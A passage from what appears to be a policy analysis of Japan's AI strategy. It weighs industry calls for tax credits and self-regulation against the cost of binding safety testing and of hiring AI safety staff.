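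Being more ambitious doesn't have to involve building a bigger model. One expert in the working group on industrial structure doubted that Japan could win by competing directly with countries that are several years ahead and have vastly larger budgets. Other comments favoured AI for particular industries and robots, where Japanese companies have data that foreign developers lack. Noetra's project also focuses on robots, but it still requires a large and expensive foundation model.

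The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, wants more support for investment and worries about stricter rules. In its June 2026 comments on the draft second plan, it asked for larger tax credits for AI research and easier access to public procurement for start-ups. It warned that the cost of keeping up with changing rules could make companies hold back, and it wanted self-regulation under guidelines to remain the norm.

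The federation also proposed reducing or removing a company's liability if it had followed the guidelines, arguing correctly that companies otherwise have little incentive to follow them. But because the guidelines set no minimum standard, an injured customer could bear the losses caused by a company's poor testing. The proposal would be safer if companies had to pass specific tests and an independent reviewer checked the results.

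Hiring more safety specialists would take little money away from growth. If a specialist costs ¥20 million a year, including overheads, 1% of the first year's aid to Noetra's project would pay for about 190 people for a year, almost the 200 that Takaichi wanted for AISI. Binding rules involve a harder choice, because requiring developers to test a model before release could delay a useful product or lead a foreign developer to launch it later in Japan than elsewhere.
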